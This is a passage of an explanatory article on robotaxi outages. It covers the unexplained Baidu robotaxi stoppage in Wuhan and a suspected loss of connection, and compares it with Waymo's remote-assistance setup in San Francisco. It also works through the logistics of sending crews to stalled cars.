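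The only official explanation is a "system failure", which the police called a preliminary finding. In July, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed any details. FintecDaily reported the same in September, after the service had partly resumed in outer districts.

Many people suspect that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers. A recorded message in one car gave a "network issue" as the cause, and Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who thought a communication breakdown was the more likely cause. A columnist in 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states this as fact without naming a source. Nothing published so far suggests that the cameras failed.

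If the suspicion is right, Wuhan was a harsher test than San Francisco because the cars lost the connection they needed for remote help, whereas Waymo's agents could still answer, though slowly. The same columnist reports that China has drafted a mandatory standard requiring cars to handle the situation with their own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. Such a rule would help a car that can see but can't call anyone, but it would help much less if the car's cameras had failed too.

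### When someone has to go to the car

Some problems need a person on the spot whatever the remote helper does:

- The car has lost the sensors it needs to pull over, and is standing in traffic.
- Someone has to clean a lens, remove a branch or replace a part.
- The connection has failed and the car can't park itself.
- A passenger is hurt, or afraid to get out.

In San Francisco, emergency crews often did this work. According to SFMTA, firefighters first try to direct the car with hand signals. If that doesn't work, they speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it can release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away. A car with dead cameras can't respond to hand signals, so the crew would lose time on the first step.

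The city documented at least four incidents on 20 December in which emergency crews moved stalled cars, while Waymo's filing mentions two. At the hearing in March, city officials said removing the cars was not the city's job, and Waymo accepted that emergency crews should be free for emergencies.

Visits also take far longer than remote answers. Suppose a company has 20 crews, and each needs half an hour to reach a car and clean its lenses. Together they can handle 40 cars an hour, so 500 cars with blocked cameras would take twelve and a half hours, compared with less than four minutes' work for the agents in the earlier example. The crews would also have to drive through the traffic jam and the dust. A company that expects dust or smoke would do better to park its cars while their cameras are still clear, and should know in advance which ones to collect first, putting a car that blocks a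 fire station ahead of one stuck in a car park.
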